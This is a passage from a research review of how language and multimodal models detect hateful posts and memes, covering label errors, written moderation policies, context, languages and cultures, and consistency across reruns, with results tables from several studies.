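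Brown and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They used four text collections that record each annotator's gender, education and, in three cases, race. The tasks were to judge whether comments were toxic or offensive and whether emails were polite. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled each text using three prompts, and the researchers compared the models' answers with each annotator's label instead of the majority label.

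No group of annotators agreed most with the models on every dataset. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Even the largest difference made a model only about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. How divided the annotators were about a text predicted agreement far better than any other factor. The choice of model and prompt also affected agreement, but less consistently.

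These results are evidence against broad bias, but they don't rule out narrower kinds. Brown and colleagues put everyone who was not white into one category and averaged over texts on all subjects. A model could agree equally often with Black and white annotators overall and still misjudge the few posts that use a reclaimed slur. Chance and Chang found little agreement between models and annotators on posts of this kind.

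### Wrong model, wrong label or different rule

Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, show how to sort disagreements. They gave GPT-4o 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers, along with the definition of hate speech that the original annotators had used. The model's majority answer over three runs contradicted the label of 313 comments that the researchers could review. Three annotators then judged these comments again, independently and blind:

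| Result of the review | Comments |
|---|---|
| All three agreed with GPT-4o | 107 |
| Two of three agreed with GPT-4o | 94 |
| Two of three agreed with the old label | 64 |
| All three agreed with the old label | 48 |

The 107 comments in the first row are probably labelling errors, and the 48 in the last row are probably model errors. People applying the same rules disagreed about the other 158, half of the total, so it makes little sense to call either the model or the label wrong.

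Weber and colleagues adopted the majority view, which changed 201 labels, 137 of them from harmless to hateful. When they repeated the test, GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.7%. They warn that this comparison favours GPT-4o. They had reviewed only the comments where it disagreed with the label, so mistakes that the model and the label shared stayed in the data. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the comments where the model and the label agreed.

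In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four multimodal models on the 2,000 memes in the second test set of Hateful Memes. At least three models contradicted the label for 489 memes, and human reviewers judged 356 of those labels wrong. If the reviewers were right, about 18% of the set is mislabelled, and a perfect detector would score only about 82%. But the reviewers followed Google's annotation guidelines and did not have the original annotators' training, so some of the changed labels may reflect a different standard. Bao and colleagues also report that publishers of the datasets they checked attributed the inconsistencies to noisy data collection and to standards that had since changed.

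Opposite labels on similar memes can both be correct, because the Hateful Memes dataset deliberately includes harmless near-copies of hateful memes, such as the same picture with a different caption. *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) points to memes of a running Black man, some labelled hateful and others not, but this difference doesn't by itself show that any of the labels are wrong.

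Differences in definition can be larger than either kind of error. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, relabelled memes from five collections to build MemeMind. Their "harmful" category covers discrimination as well as general insults, violence, vulgarity and content that provokes social conflict. Relabelling changed 36% of the labels taken from Hateful Memes, mainly because the new definition was broader. A detector that reproduced every original label would therefore match only about 64% of MemeMind's labels for the same memes.

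Asking the same people to judge an item under both rules can reveal a difference in definition. One of the German comments jokes that the smaller someone's brain is, the wider they open their mouth. This is hate speech under the newspapers' rules, which cover insults of any kind, but not under the Hateful Memes definition, because it attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. A model that does not flag the comment may be correctly applying a different rule from the newspapers'.

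### Rude tone and intolerant content in *Beyond Hate*

Herrmann and colleagues examined what the label "hateful" measures. They had annotators relabel a random sample of 2,030 memes, about a fifth of the Hateful Memes dataset. The annotators marked each meme for *incivility*, a rude or dismissive tone, and *intolerance*, content that threatens pluralism, for example through prejudice, segregation or calls for violence. They also chose from three kinds of incivility and nine of intolerance, which the researchers later merged into two yes-or-no labels.

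The old "hateful" label matches the intolerance label for 89% of the memes and the incivility label for 80%. Annotators in 2020 had labelled at least 91% of the racist, sexist and religiously intolerant memes hateful. They had done so for only 35% of the politically intolerant memes, such as calls to eliminate political opponents, which is the same as the share of hateful memes in the whole sample. This low figure reflects the scope of the original definition, which doesn't protect political opinions, rather than a labelling mistake. A high score on Hateful Memes is therefore no evidence that a model detects attacks on political opponents well.

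The researchers then tested GPT-5.1 and two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, on 407 of the memes. The prompts included a definition of each term. The table shows zero-shot accuracy, with the approximate score of a detector that flags nothing, calculated from the share of each label in the full sample:

| Question | Flags nothing | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5.1 |
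|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hateful? | 65% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Is it intolerant? | 63% | 49% | 58% | 81% |
| Is it uncivil? | 56% | 61% | 56% | 74% |

GPT-5.1 recognized intolerant content better than rude tone. Vaguer labels for tone probably don't explain the difference, since the experts agreed with each other about equally on both. Neither open model did well at recognizing either, and on intolerance both scored below a detector that flags nothing.

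GPT-5.1 also had almost the same error rates for hatefulness and intolerance. It missed 17% of hateful memes and flagged 22% of the others, compared with 16% and 21% for intolerance. These rates are consistent with GPT-5.1 applying a definition of hate close to intolerance, but they don't prove it. A direct test would compare how often it labels rude but tolerant memes as hateful with how often it does so for polite but intolerant ones. The published error rates don't separate these two groups. At its error rates for hatefulness, about a third of the memes that GPT-5.1 flags as hateful are harmless according to the old labels.

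The open models improved when Herrmann and colleagues fine-tuned them, and the choice of labels affected which errors they made. Qwen missed 58% of hateful memes and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest when trained on the old label. When trained on the new labels, it missed 36% of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest. Training on both sets of labels brought its accuracy to 82% on hatefulness, 81% on intolerance and 82% on incivility, so a small model matched or beat GPT-5.1 on all three. Its accuracy on incivility was 70% after training on the old label alone, compared with 77% after training on the new labels, which makes sense if the old label contains little information about tone.

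### From the word "hateful" to a written policy

A prompt that only asks whether a meme is "hateful" leaves the definition to the model, which learned it from training data that nobody outside the developer can inspect. A policy in the prompt replaces that definition with explicit categories and exceptions. For example, the policy prompt in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) defines three categories: "hate speech" attacks people for a protected characteristic, "offensive" covers profanity and insults without such an attack, and "normal" covers everything else. The rude German comment would be offensive under this policy, and a platform could decide separately whether to remove offensive posts.

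Even a clear policy doesn't settle every case. The same study adds a "playbook" of more detailed interpretations of the policy, learned from labelled posts, including clauses on counterspeech and on people who refer to themselves. With a playbook learned using Gemini 4 Argon, a recent Google model, macro-F1 over the three categories was still only 68%.

The advantage for inspection is easier to demonstrate. Chance and Chang compare the published rules of several moderation systems. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses a public standard under which hateful content "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A user whose friendly use of a reclaimed slur was flagged can cite this wording to argue that the system misapplied its own rule. WildGuard has a hate speech category but does not define it, and its output does not show which category led to a verdict.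 OpenAI's moderation service publishes its categories but not the score at which a post counts as a violation.

### Rules, exceptions and missing information

A moderator also has to work out how the rules fit together. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, broken into 93 basic rules with 92 relations between them. One rule can override another, as when a ban on images of sexual violence has an exception for posts that condemn it. Other rules apply only if another condition holds, or change how strict another rule is. The benchmark has 2,166 image-text pairs about nudity, dangerous acts and injury. It doesn't cover hate speech, but hate policies have similar exceptions for counterspeech and reclaimed slurs.

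The models had to say which rules a case met, how the rules were related and whether there was enough information to decide. For cases without enough information, the researchers then supplied the audience and purpose of the post, such as a general audience and a medical purpose, and asked for a verdict. The first four rows give macro-F1, and the last gives the share of cases in which a model was right under every audience and purpose:

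| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | 56.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 63.0 | 91.2 |
| How rules are related | 55.5 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 37.1 | 86.7 |
| Whether information suffices | 51.7 | 38.6 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Verdict with added context | 64.0 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 91.5 |
| All verdicts on a case correct | 30.0% | 28.5% | 34.7% | 35.4% | 84.2% |

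The last row matters most for a platform with many exceptions. Claude often gave the right verdict for one audience or purpose, but got all the variants of a case right only about a third of the time. The human figures come from just two experts on part of the data, but that can't explain so large a gap.

Spelling out the individual rules and their relations in the prompt didn't help much. It changed the models' scores for judging whether the information was sufficient by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models force a decision when information is missing. But GPT-5.4 and Claude also did badly on cases where the image and the text were each sufficient on its own, so they cannot simply have been making a decision in every case.

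Training a model for moderation did not teach it the structure of the rules either. LLaVAGuard, an open model built for safety work, recognized prohibited content best of all the models, with an F1 of 83.7, but scored 4.7 on the relations between rules, such as when a policy allows a harmful image.

### Whether verdicts follow a changed criterion

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested more directly whether models use the rule they are given. They asked four language models to judge the same texts under each of three criteria. The *appearance* criterion covers prominent offensive language, *intention* covers the author's hostility, and *demonstration* covers usable instructions for causing harm. A text asking how to get away with murder shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, so a model should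 flag it under *intention* but not under *demonstration*. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

Scoring each criterion separately can miss this failure. A model that ignores the criterion will still be right under both whenever they call for the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often a model got both verdicts right, first for texts where the two should match and then for texts where they should differ:

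| Criteria, texts and model | Verdicts should match | Verdicts should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and intention, online comments, GPT-5.2 | 46% | 74% |
| Appearance and intention, online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 72% |
| Intention and demonstration, chatbot requests, GPT-5.2 | 59% | 17% |
| Intention and demonstration, chatbot requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 7% |

The first two rows concern the distinction between tone and content that Herrmann and colleagues drew for memes. The models got both verdicts right for nearly three-quarters of the comments where the verdicts should differ. This alone doesn't show that they can draw the distinction, because a model that flagged everything for appearance and nothing for intention would also get most of these comments right, but would fail whenever the verdicts should match. Gemini tended towards this pattern. It caught 91% of the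 comments that broke the appearance rule but wrongly flagged many others, and it caught only 25% of those with hostile intent. Its verdicts therefore differed between the two criteria partly because it applied one more strictly than the other.

The correct answers in this study are approximate. GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the ratings into labels. In a check of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched these labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Labeling errors at these rates could explain some of the failures on tone and intent, but could hardly explain scores as low as 7% and 17%.

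In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often a policy changes a model's decision. They first asked two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to remove or allow 500 posts without a policy. Then they added either a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanization, or a strict one, which removes all offensive language regardless of intent. The permissive policy reversed 51% of Llama's removals and 73% of Mistral's. The strict policy reversed 48% of Llama's decisions to allow a post and 58% of Mistral's. When the models kept their first decision, they usually did so with high confidence.

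Barreto and colleagues overstate models' resistance to the policy by counting every verdict a model doesn't reverse as resistance. They treated all the posts a model had removed as conflicts with the permissive policy, and all the posts it had allowed as conflicts with the strict one. But a post that openly dehumanizes a group should be removed even under the permissive policy, and a harmless post should be allowed even under the strict one, so a model that keeps its verdict in these cases is following the policy. The same problem affects their finding that fine-tuning Llama on the strict policy made it more resistant, because most of the posts it still allowed were labeled neither hateful nor offensive in the dataset.

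### Adaptable rules or a fixed sense of harm

Supporters of written policies argue that a platform can change what a model removes by editing a document, and that outsiders can check the verdicts against the text. Barreto and colleagues' own results partly support them, since even small models reversed about half or more of their verdicts when the policy changed. Bao and colleagues' results also partly support them. In a test that swapped two rules about violence, their system detected up to 95% of images of school bullying under the rule written for bullying, but only 36–68% under the rule about violent protests. Chance and Chang found that they could steer only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, which favours this approach over a policy fixed in training.

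Others doubt that a model's trained sense of harm is so easy to override. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, because models that merge intent with instructions cannot be applying the two criteria separately. The results on RuleSafe-VL are compatible with this view, but another possible explanation is that the models are flexible enough and still can't work out what a complicated set of exceptions requires.

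Wang and Song's experiment with short sentences, described in the previous section, supports both positions. Hy4 followed the written definition when it did not flag attacks on immigrants, whom the definition left out, but it also missed many attacks on women, a group the definition covered.

The evidence suggests that a policy in the prompt can fairly easily make a model stricter or more lenient, but is less reliable at changing its verdicts on the specific posts that a new clause concerns. When Chance and Chang allowed reclaimed slurs, for example, ShieldGemma also became more lenient towards derogatory uses. A platform can test for this problem whenever it edits a rule. If it stops prohibiting comparisons of women to household objects, as Meta did, the model should allow memes whose only offence is the "dishwasher" joke and still catch those that break another clause. Checking only the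 first group would not distinguish a model that applies the change correctly from one that has become more lenient about everything.

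## Surrounding posts, languages and cultures

A model can apply a policy only to the content it is given. In most of the tests described so far, that was a single image, sometimes with the caption as separate text, while a moderator on a platform can usually look at the whole post.

### What the post changes

The surrounding post can show who "you" refers to in the skunk meme captioned "love the way you smell today". The meme is a family joke if someone posts it with the line "my brother after football practice", but an attack on Muslims if they post it above a news story about a new mosque. A detector that sees only the image has to give both posts the same label, so it will get one wrong.

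A moderator may also be able to see the replies, the author's earlier posts and the community where the meme was posted. Earlier posts can show whether someone who uses a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it names. The community can determine what a word means. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meme about knowing the difference between a "stack" and a "heap", which is about computer memory in a programmers' forum but could be about piles of objects elsewhere.

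Zhao and colleagues tested how well models use such surroundings on 1,565 Reddit posts, most of them jokes and complaints unrelated to hate. In one task, the model had to decide whether the post's text explains the meme or the meme illustrates a point the text already makes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83.2% of the time and GPT-4o 72.5%. In another, the model had to say whether the top comment supported, disputed or extended the post, and whether the commenter meant it literally. Gemini scored 71.3%, while GPT-4o scored 58.8%, no better than a text-only model given written descriptions of the memes (59.3%).

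### M3: memes with and without their posts

In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models detect hateful memes without further training or examples. They gave the models each meme twice, once alone and once with the text of its post. Their dataset, M3, has 2,455 memes collected in early 2024 with the posts they appeared in: 1,400 from 4chan's politics board, 526 from X and 529 from the Chinese platform Weibo. Of the memes, 1,318 are labelled hateful.

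The table shows four of the models. The false positive rates are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy, meme only | Accuracy, with post | Recall, meme only | Recall, with post | Harmless memes flagged, meme only | Harmless memes flagged, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 67.0% | 73.4% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 89.5% | 6% | 20% |
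| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% | 86.0% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 9% | 15% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 76.7% | 77.1% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 1% | 6% |

When given the surrounding post, all four models flagged more hateful memes and more harmless ones. Gemini 3 had missed most of the hateful memes without the post, so it had more room to improve. It caught 240 more and wrongly flagged 81 more harmless ones. GPT-4o had already caught four-fifths of the hateful memes. With the post, it caught about 124 more but wrongly flagged roughly 150 more harmless ones. Its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but a platform would notice a much larger change in its behaviour than that figure suggests.

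Xing and colleagues conclude that adding the post's text often fails to improve detection and can make it worse. This is fair for accuracy, which rose for two of the eight models, fell for five and stayed the same for one, a small LLaVA that flagged every meme with and without the text. But they don't mention in this conclusion that recall rose for half of the models, including both commercial ones. In an appendix, they instead write that post text consistently improves performance across platforms, which their figures don't support. For the four models they tested on each platform separately, accuracy rose in six of the twelve model-platform combinations and fell in the other six.

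The models also had to name the type of hate, choosing one or more of eight categories such as religion, race or health status. Including the post lowered most models' scores on this task. Gemini's macro-F1 fell from 64.6% to 59.7% and GPT-4o's from 60.9% to 53.4%, and only the two LLaVA models improved. The labeling method may explain part of this. Models proposed both sets of labels, but the prompt for the hateful-or-normal label included the post, while the prompt for the category asked only about the content of the image. A tested model could therefore lose points for changing its category because of something in the post.

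### Results by platform

Gemini 3 did very differently on the three platforms. These are results with the post included, and the numbers of hateful memes follow from the published rates:

| Platform | Hateful memes | Gemini 3, precision | Gemini 3, recall | Qwen3-VL-8B, precision | Qwen3-VL-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 1,062 of 1,400 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 87.7% | 89.4% |
| X | 132 of 526 | 87.5% | 10.6% | 77.1% | 84.1% |
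| Weibo | 124 of 529 | 100% | 16.9% | 95.4% | 66.9% |

On Weibo, every meme that Gemini flagged was hateful, but it flagged only 21 and missed the other 103 hateful memes. Its accuracy was 80.5%, only 3.9 percentage points above the 76.6% that a detector would get by flagging nothing.

Gemini detected 240 more hateful memes when it was also given the surrounding post, but 232 of them were on 4chan, with only five on Weibo and three on X. On 4chan, the share of harmless memes it flagged also rose, from 12% to 36%. Posts there are full of slurs and profanity, so Gemini may have been reacting to hostile words in the post rather than using the post to understand the meme. The published results aren't enough to tell which.

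Xing and colleagues link the poor recall on X and Weibo partly to language, since 4chan is mostly English and Weibo mostly Chinese. Language can't be the whole explanation, because most of the posts from X appear to be in Latin script, and Gemini's recall was even lower there than on Weibo. The hate on 4chan is also blunt, while on X it tends to be embedded in arguments about politics and war. A model that recognizes only blunt hate would produce much the same results whatever language the posts were in.

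### Who labelled M3

Three multimodal models (GLM-4v-flash, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) proposed the labels in M3, which is its main weakness. When they largely agreed, the system accepted their answer. People reviewed the other cases and dropped those that remained ambiguous. Three graduates then voted to approve or reject the remaining 3,179 memes, but could not relabel them, which left 2,455. The hardest cases are therefore missing, so models would probably do worse on the full range of what people post than they do on M3.

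The procedure may also favour some of the models tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the three labellers, was also tested and had the highest accuracy, 90.3% without the post, but it was partly marked against its own labels. Qwen3-VL-8B, which came second, is a newer model from the same family and may label memes similarly. Being related to a labeller did not guarantee a good score, however, since GLM-4.1V and both LLaVA models did worse than GPT-4o. Gemini had no relative among the labellers, so some of the memes it "missed" may reflect a narrower definition of hate than theirs. Comparing one model with and without the post is safer than ranking the models against each other.

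Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched 90% of the labels without seeing the posts, which also suggests that the post rarely determined the label. A stricter test would show the same meme under two posts, one that makes it hateful and one that makes it harmless, much like the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset. Xing and colleagues did not build such pairs, so M3 is better evidence of how models react to extra text than of whether they understand how that text changes a meme's meaning.

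### The same meme in five countries

Even with the full post, people in different countries can disagree about whether a meme is hateful. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) redrew 300 English memes with captions in German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, using translations checked by native speakers. At least five people in each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) then judged every meme in their own language, using the UN's definition of hate speech.

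On average, the majority labels of two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. Random groups of annotators drawn from all five countries agreed on 79%, so nationality explains some of the disagreement but far from all of it. The United States and India agreed least, at 67%. The United States and China agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people.

One meme has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators considered it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events led to a national argument about refugees. Someone who doesn't know this reads the caption as a harmless remark about a holiday trip.

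Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain why American and Indian labels conflicted. More than half of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities or social norms. Only about 5% concerned language errors, so better translation would not have removed most of the disagreement.

The researchers then tested five large multimodal models without examples. The table shows how often GPT-4o matched each country's labels when both the memes and the prompt were in English, along with how well each country's annotators agreed among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha):

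| Annotators | Memes labelled hateful | Agreement within the country | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 0.47 | 75.8% |
| Germany | 59% | 0.45 | 72.2% |
| Mexico | 55% | 0.39 | 69.2% |
| China | 63% | 0.43 | 68.7% |
| India | 60% | 0.40 | 63.1% |

In 42 of 50 combinations of model, meme language and input, the models came closest to the American annotators' labels. Bui and colleagues interpret this as a cultural bias towards the United States, which is plausible, but part of the gap may have other causes. The American annotators agreed with one another most, and consistent labels are easier for any model to match. The memes also came from an English-language website, so they may be more familiar to both the models and the Americans.

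Telling the model which country it was judging for did not fix the problem. When the prompt named Germany, GPT-4o's accuracy on the German memes, measured against the German labels, fell by two points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

### Prompts in the language of the meme

Bui and colleagues found that writing the instructions in the users' own language made no significant difference to how well GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL matched the relevant country's labels for memes. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) covers more models and uses existing collections of memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. It tests English and native-language prompts, both without examples and with one example per label.

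False alarms caused most of GPT-4o mini's steep fall in F1, described earlier, when the prompt for Arabic memes was in Arabic. The share of harmless memes it flagged rose from 22% to 57%, while the share of hateful memes it missed dropped from 14% to 7%. The researchers attribute this to the Arabic prompt making the model react to sensitive words regardless of context. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 held steady and it was very accurate on harmless memes, but it missed half of the hateful memes with the English prompt and 54% with the Arabic one.

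Here are the average F1 scores over all six languages for five of the seven general models:

| Model | No examples, English prompt | No examples, native prompt | With examples, English prompt | With examples, native prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
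| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Without examples, native-language prompts lowered the average for five of the seven models and barely changed Gemini's. For zero-shot use, then, these averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that native-language prompts significantly improve detection. With examples, native-language prompts helped four models and hurt three. Adding examples generally helped more than changing the language.

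The effect is also uneven across languages, which an average can hide. More than four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total loss comes from Arabic, and its score on Italian memes rose with the Italian prompt. The German results deserve little weight because the published error rates are consistent with a test of only about 19 memes. The study also says these memes come from the collection by Bui and colleagues, whose German captions are translated from English.

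*AHA-Memes* reports results for newer models on 1,000 Arabic test memes, about a third of them hateful. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 45.7% of the hateful memes, GPT-5 caught 28.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught only 10.4%. The published accuracy implies that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged about four harmless memes. Like Gemini 3 on Weibo, it raised almost no false alarms but detected very little hateful content. The choice of model mattered more than the form of the prompt, though asking Gemini 3.5 Flash to explain itself in Arabic made it perform worse.

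The researchers also read through Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes. It had recognized the meme templates and read the Arabic dialects correctly, but treated indirect attacks on sects, religions or women as humour or satire. Better text recognition would not help with these errors. Adding five similar labelled memes to the prompt of Qwen3-VL-8B raised its recall from 31.8% to 45.4%.

### What translation loses

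A platform could instead translate everything into English and use one English prompt. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* illustrates the risk with an Arabic meme in which one partner in a quarrelling couple complains, "You made me hate girls." In colloquial Arabic this is exaggerated frustration, close to "you've put me off dating". Translated literally into English, it looks like hatred of a protected group, and the model flagged it.

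Translation can also cause detectors to miss hateful content. Translation from Bengali can remove the signs of sarcasm and leave a bland sentence that no detector would flag. Arabic dialect and allusions to local politics can likewise turn into neutral phrases.

To measure the effect, the researchers translated the captions with Google Translate and gave the models the translations with the original picture. They report that all the models did best with the original captions. However, the words printed on the picture stayed in the original language, so the models received two versions of the caption that might not match. Some of the drop in performance could come from that mismatch rather than from lost meaning.

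Native speakers also rated samples of the translations from 1 to 4 for how well they kept the meaning. Translations into English scored 4.00 from German, 3.75 from Arabic, 3.00 from Bengali and 2.89 from Spanish. A translation system can score well on average and still reverse the meaning of the one phrase that decides a verdict, as happened with the Arabic quarrel meme.

The memes redrawn by Bui and colleagues avoid the mismatch because picture and caption are in the same language, although they test translation out of English instead of into it. Measured against the same American labels, GPT-4o's accuracy was 75.8% on the English memes, 74.7% on the Spanish, 71.3% on the Mandarin and 69.7% on the Hindi. Changing the language from English to Hindi lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Keeping the memes in English but scoring GPT-4o against the Indian labels lowered it by almost 13, so in this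 comparison changing the audience had about twice the effect of changing the language.

### Text in Southeast Asian languages

Text-only tests make it easier to see how language affects detection. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted the English HateCheck sentences for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators edited machine translations of 655 sentence templates. Local experts, guided by each country's laws, chose the protected groups to insert, so the groups differ between countries. People living with HIV, for instance, are on the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam but not for Indonesia or Thailand. Native speakers then checked the finished sentences, and the researchers kept 13,579 on which all three annotators agreed.

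They also had a language model write 19,802 more colloquial sentences. The table gives F1 scores without fine-tuning, first for the checked sentences and then for the colloquial ones:

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 89.0 / 81.5 | 82.6 / 74.8 | 80.2 / 77.2 | 87.6 / 84.9 |
| Gemini | 84.6 / 75.3 | 78.5 / 64.1 | 76.5 / 71.8 | 79.8 / 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 / 59.8 | 66.0 / 53.9 | 67.0 / 58.5 | 77.3 / 66.7 |

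The best model did well in all four languages, though its score varied by almost nine points between them. All three models did worse on colloquial sentences, and DeepSeek's score fell by up to 15 points. Part of that drop may come from flaws in the sentences, since some carry the wrong label or sound unnatural. In a check of 100 sentences per language, only 61% in Tagalog and 80% in Vietnamese met all the quality criteria.

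The models handled threats and slurs well but struggled with negated statements and indirect insults. They did worst on counterspeech, which also causes false alarms in English.

Fine-tuning on local social media posts helped in some languages and hurt in others. The open model Gemma's score rose from 76.6 to 82.3 in Thai but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues took the Mandarin test sentences from an earlier Singaporean collection, and they suspect that the training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings found in those sentences. None of the tests deliberately mixes languages, such as Tagalog with English, although people in the region often write that way and some do it to evade moderation.

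## Whether the same content gets the same judgement

A moderator that is right about 85% of posts may still treat identical posts differently. Suppose model A always misjudges the same 15 posts in a hundred, while model B has a 15% chance of misjudging any post each time it judges one. Both are 85% accurate. If two users upload the same meme, A gives both copies the same verdict, right or wrong, but B gives them different verdicts 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers would cut B's error rate from 15% to about 6% but leave A's unchanged.

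Researchers can test consistency by asking a model about the same item again, rewording the question, changing the item in a way that should not affect the judgement, or asking another model or a newer version of the same one.

### Easy questions with near-copies

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined repeated questions with small changes. Their 544 questions have nothing to do with hate and are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four near-copies. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, that chance is:

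c/6 × (c − 1)/5 × (c − 2)/4 × (c − 3)/3

A model with five right answers out of six is right 83% of the time, but the chance of drawing four right answers is only one in three. For a whole group, the researchers multiplied the chances for its four questions. These are the averages for the five best models:

| Requirement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96.9% |
| Right on four tries at the same question | 95.5% |
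| Right on four tries at each of four near-copies | 85.8% |

Repetition alone lowered these models' scores by little more than a percentage point. The last figure, 85.8%, is lower mainly because it requires four correct answers instead of one. If a model had a 95.5% chance of answering each of four unrelated questions correctly, it would get all four right 83% of the time, not far below 85.8%. A model's success on one question was therefore weak evidence that it would succeed on a near-copy.

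Weaker models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The pattern is relevant to moderation because memes also require a model to interpret pictures. The numbers may not apply, however, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and questions about hate, unlike questions about mugs, often have no single right answer.

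### Asking again

Few studies of hateful content report how often a model's verdict changes when it is given the same content again. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* used a fixed random seed. Both choices make results easier to repeat but hide the variation a platform might see with other settings. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of uncertainty in moderation, did not measure variation across repeated runs either.

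Most published figures are averages, and they look stable. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested filters for harmful requests to chatbots and harmful answers from them. Across five runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), a study of figurative meaning in memes, F1 varied by less than one point when the prompt stayed the same.

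Accuracy can stay steady between runs while many verdicts change, because new errors on some items cancel corrections on others. If a model judges an item correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With n such items, the variance of the accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. The share of verdicts that change between two runs is therefore 2n times the square of the standard deviation. The least stable filter had a standard deviation of 0.0074. For a test of 1,400 requests, the size of Waibl and colleagues' input set, it may have changed about 2 × 1,400 × 0.0074² = 15% of its verdicts between two runs. This is a rough estimate, since it rests on five runs and assumes that the verdicts vary independently.

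### Rewording the question

In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, switching between two prompts changed the models' scores by up to four points, more than repeating the same prompt did. Mei and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for a model that rated explanations of hateful memes from 0 to 10. The average ratings changed by at most 0.2, though individual ratings may have changed more.

Majumdar and colleagues had models judge 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky under four versions of its policy, from a bare list of labels to the full text with reasons and detailed rules. Google's open model Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under all four versions for 95% of the posts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did so for 96%. But most of these posts were plainly harmless. Human annotators judged only 27 of them unsafe, while each model changed its verdict on 40 to 50. Some of those changes were improvements,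 because the fuller versions contain new information and reduced false alarms. A purer test of consistency would use paraphrases of the policy that add no information.

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested two small language models with seven definitions of hate speech. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, but the models made different errors under different definitions. A platform that rewords its prompt and checks only the overall score could therefore start removing different people's posts without noticing.

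### Changing the item

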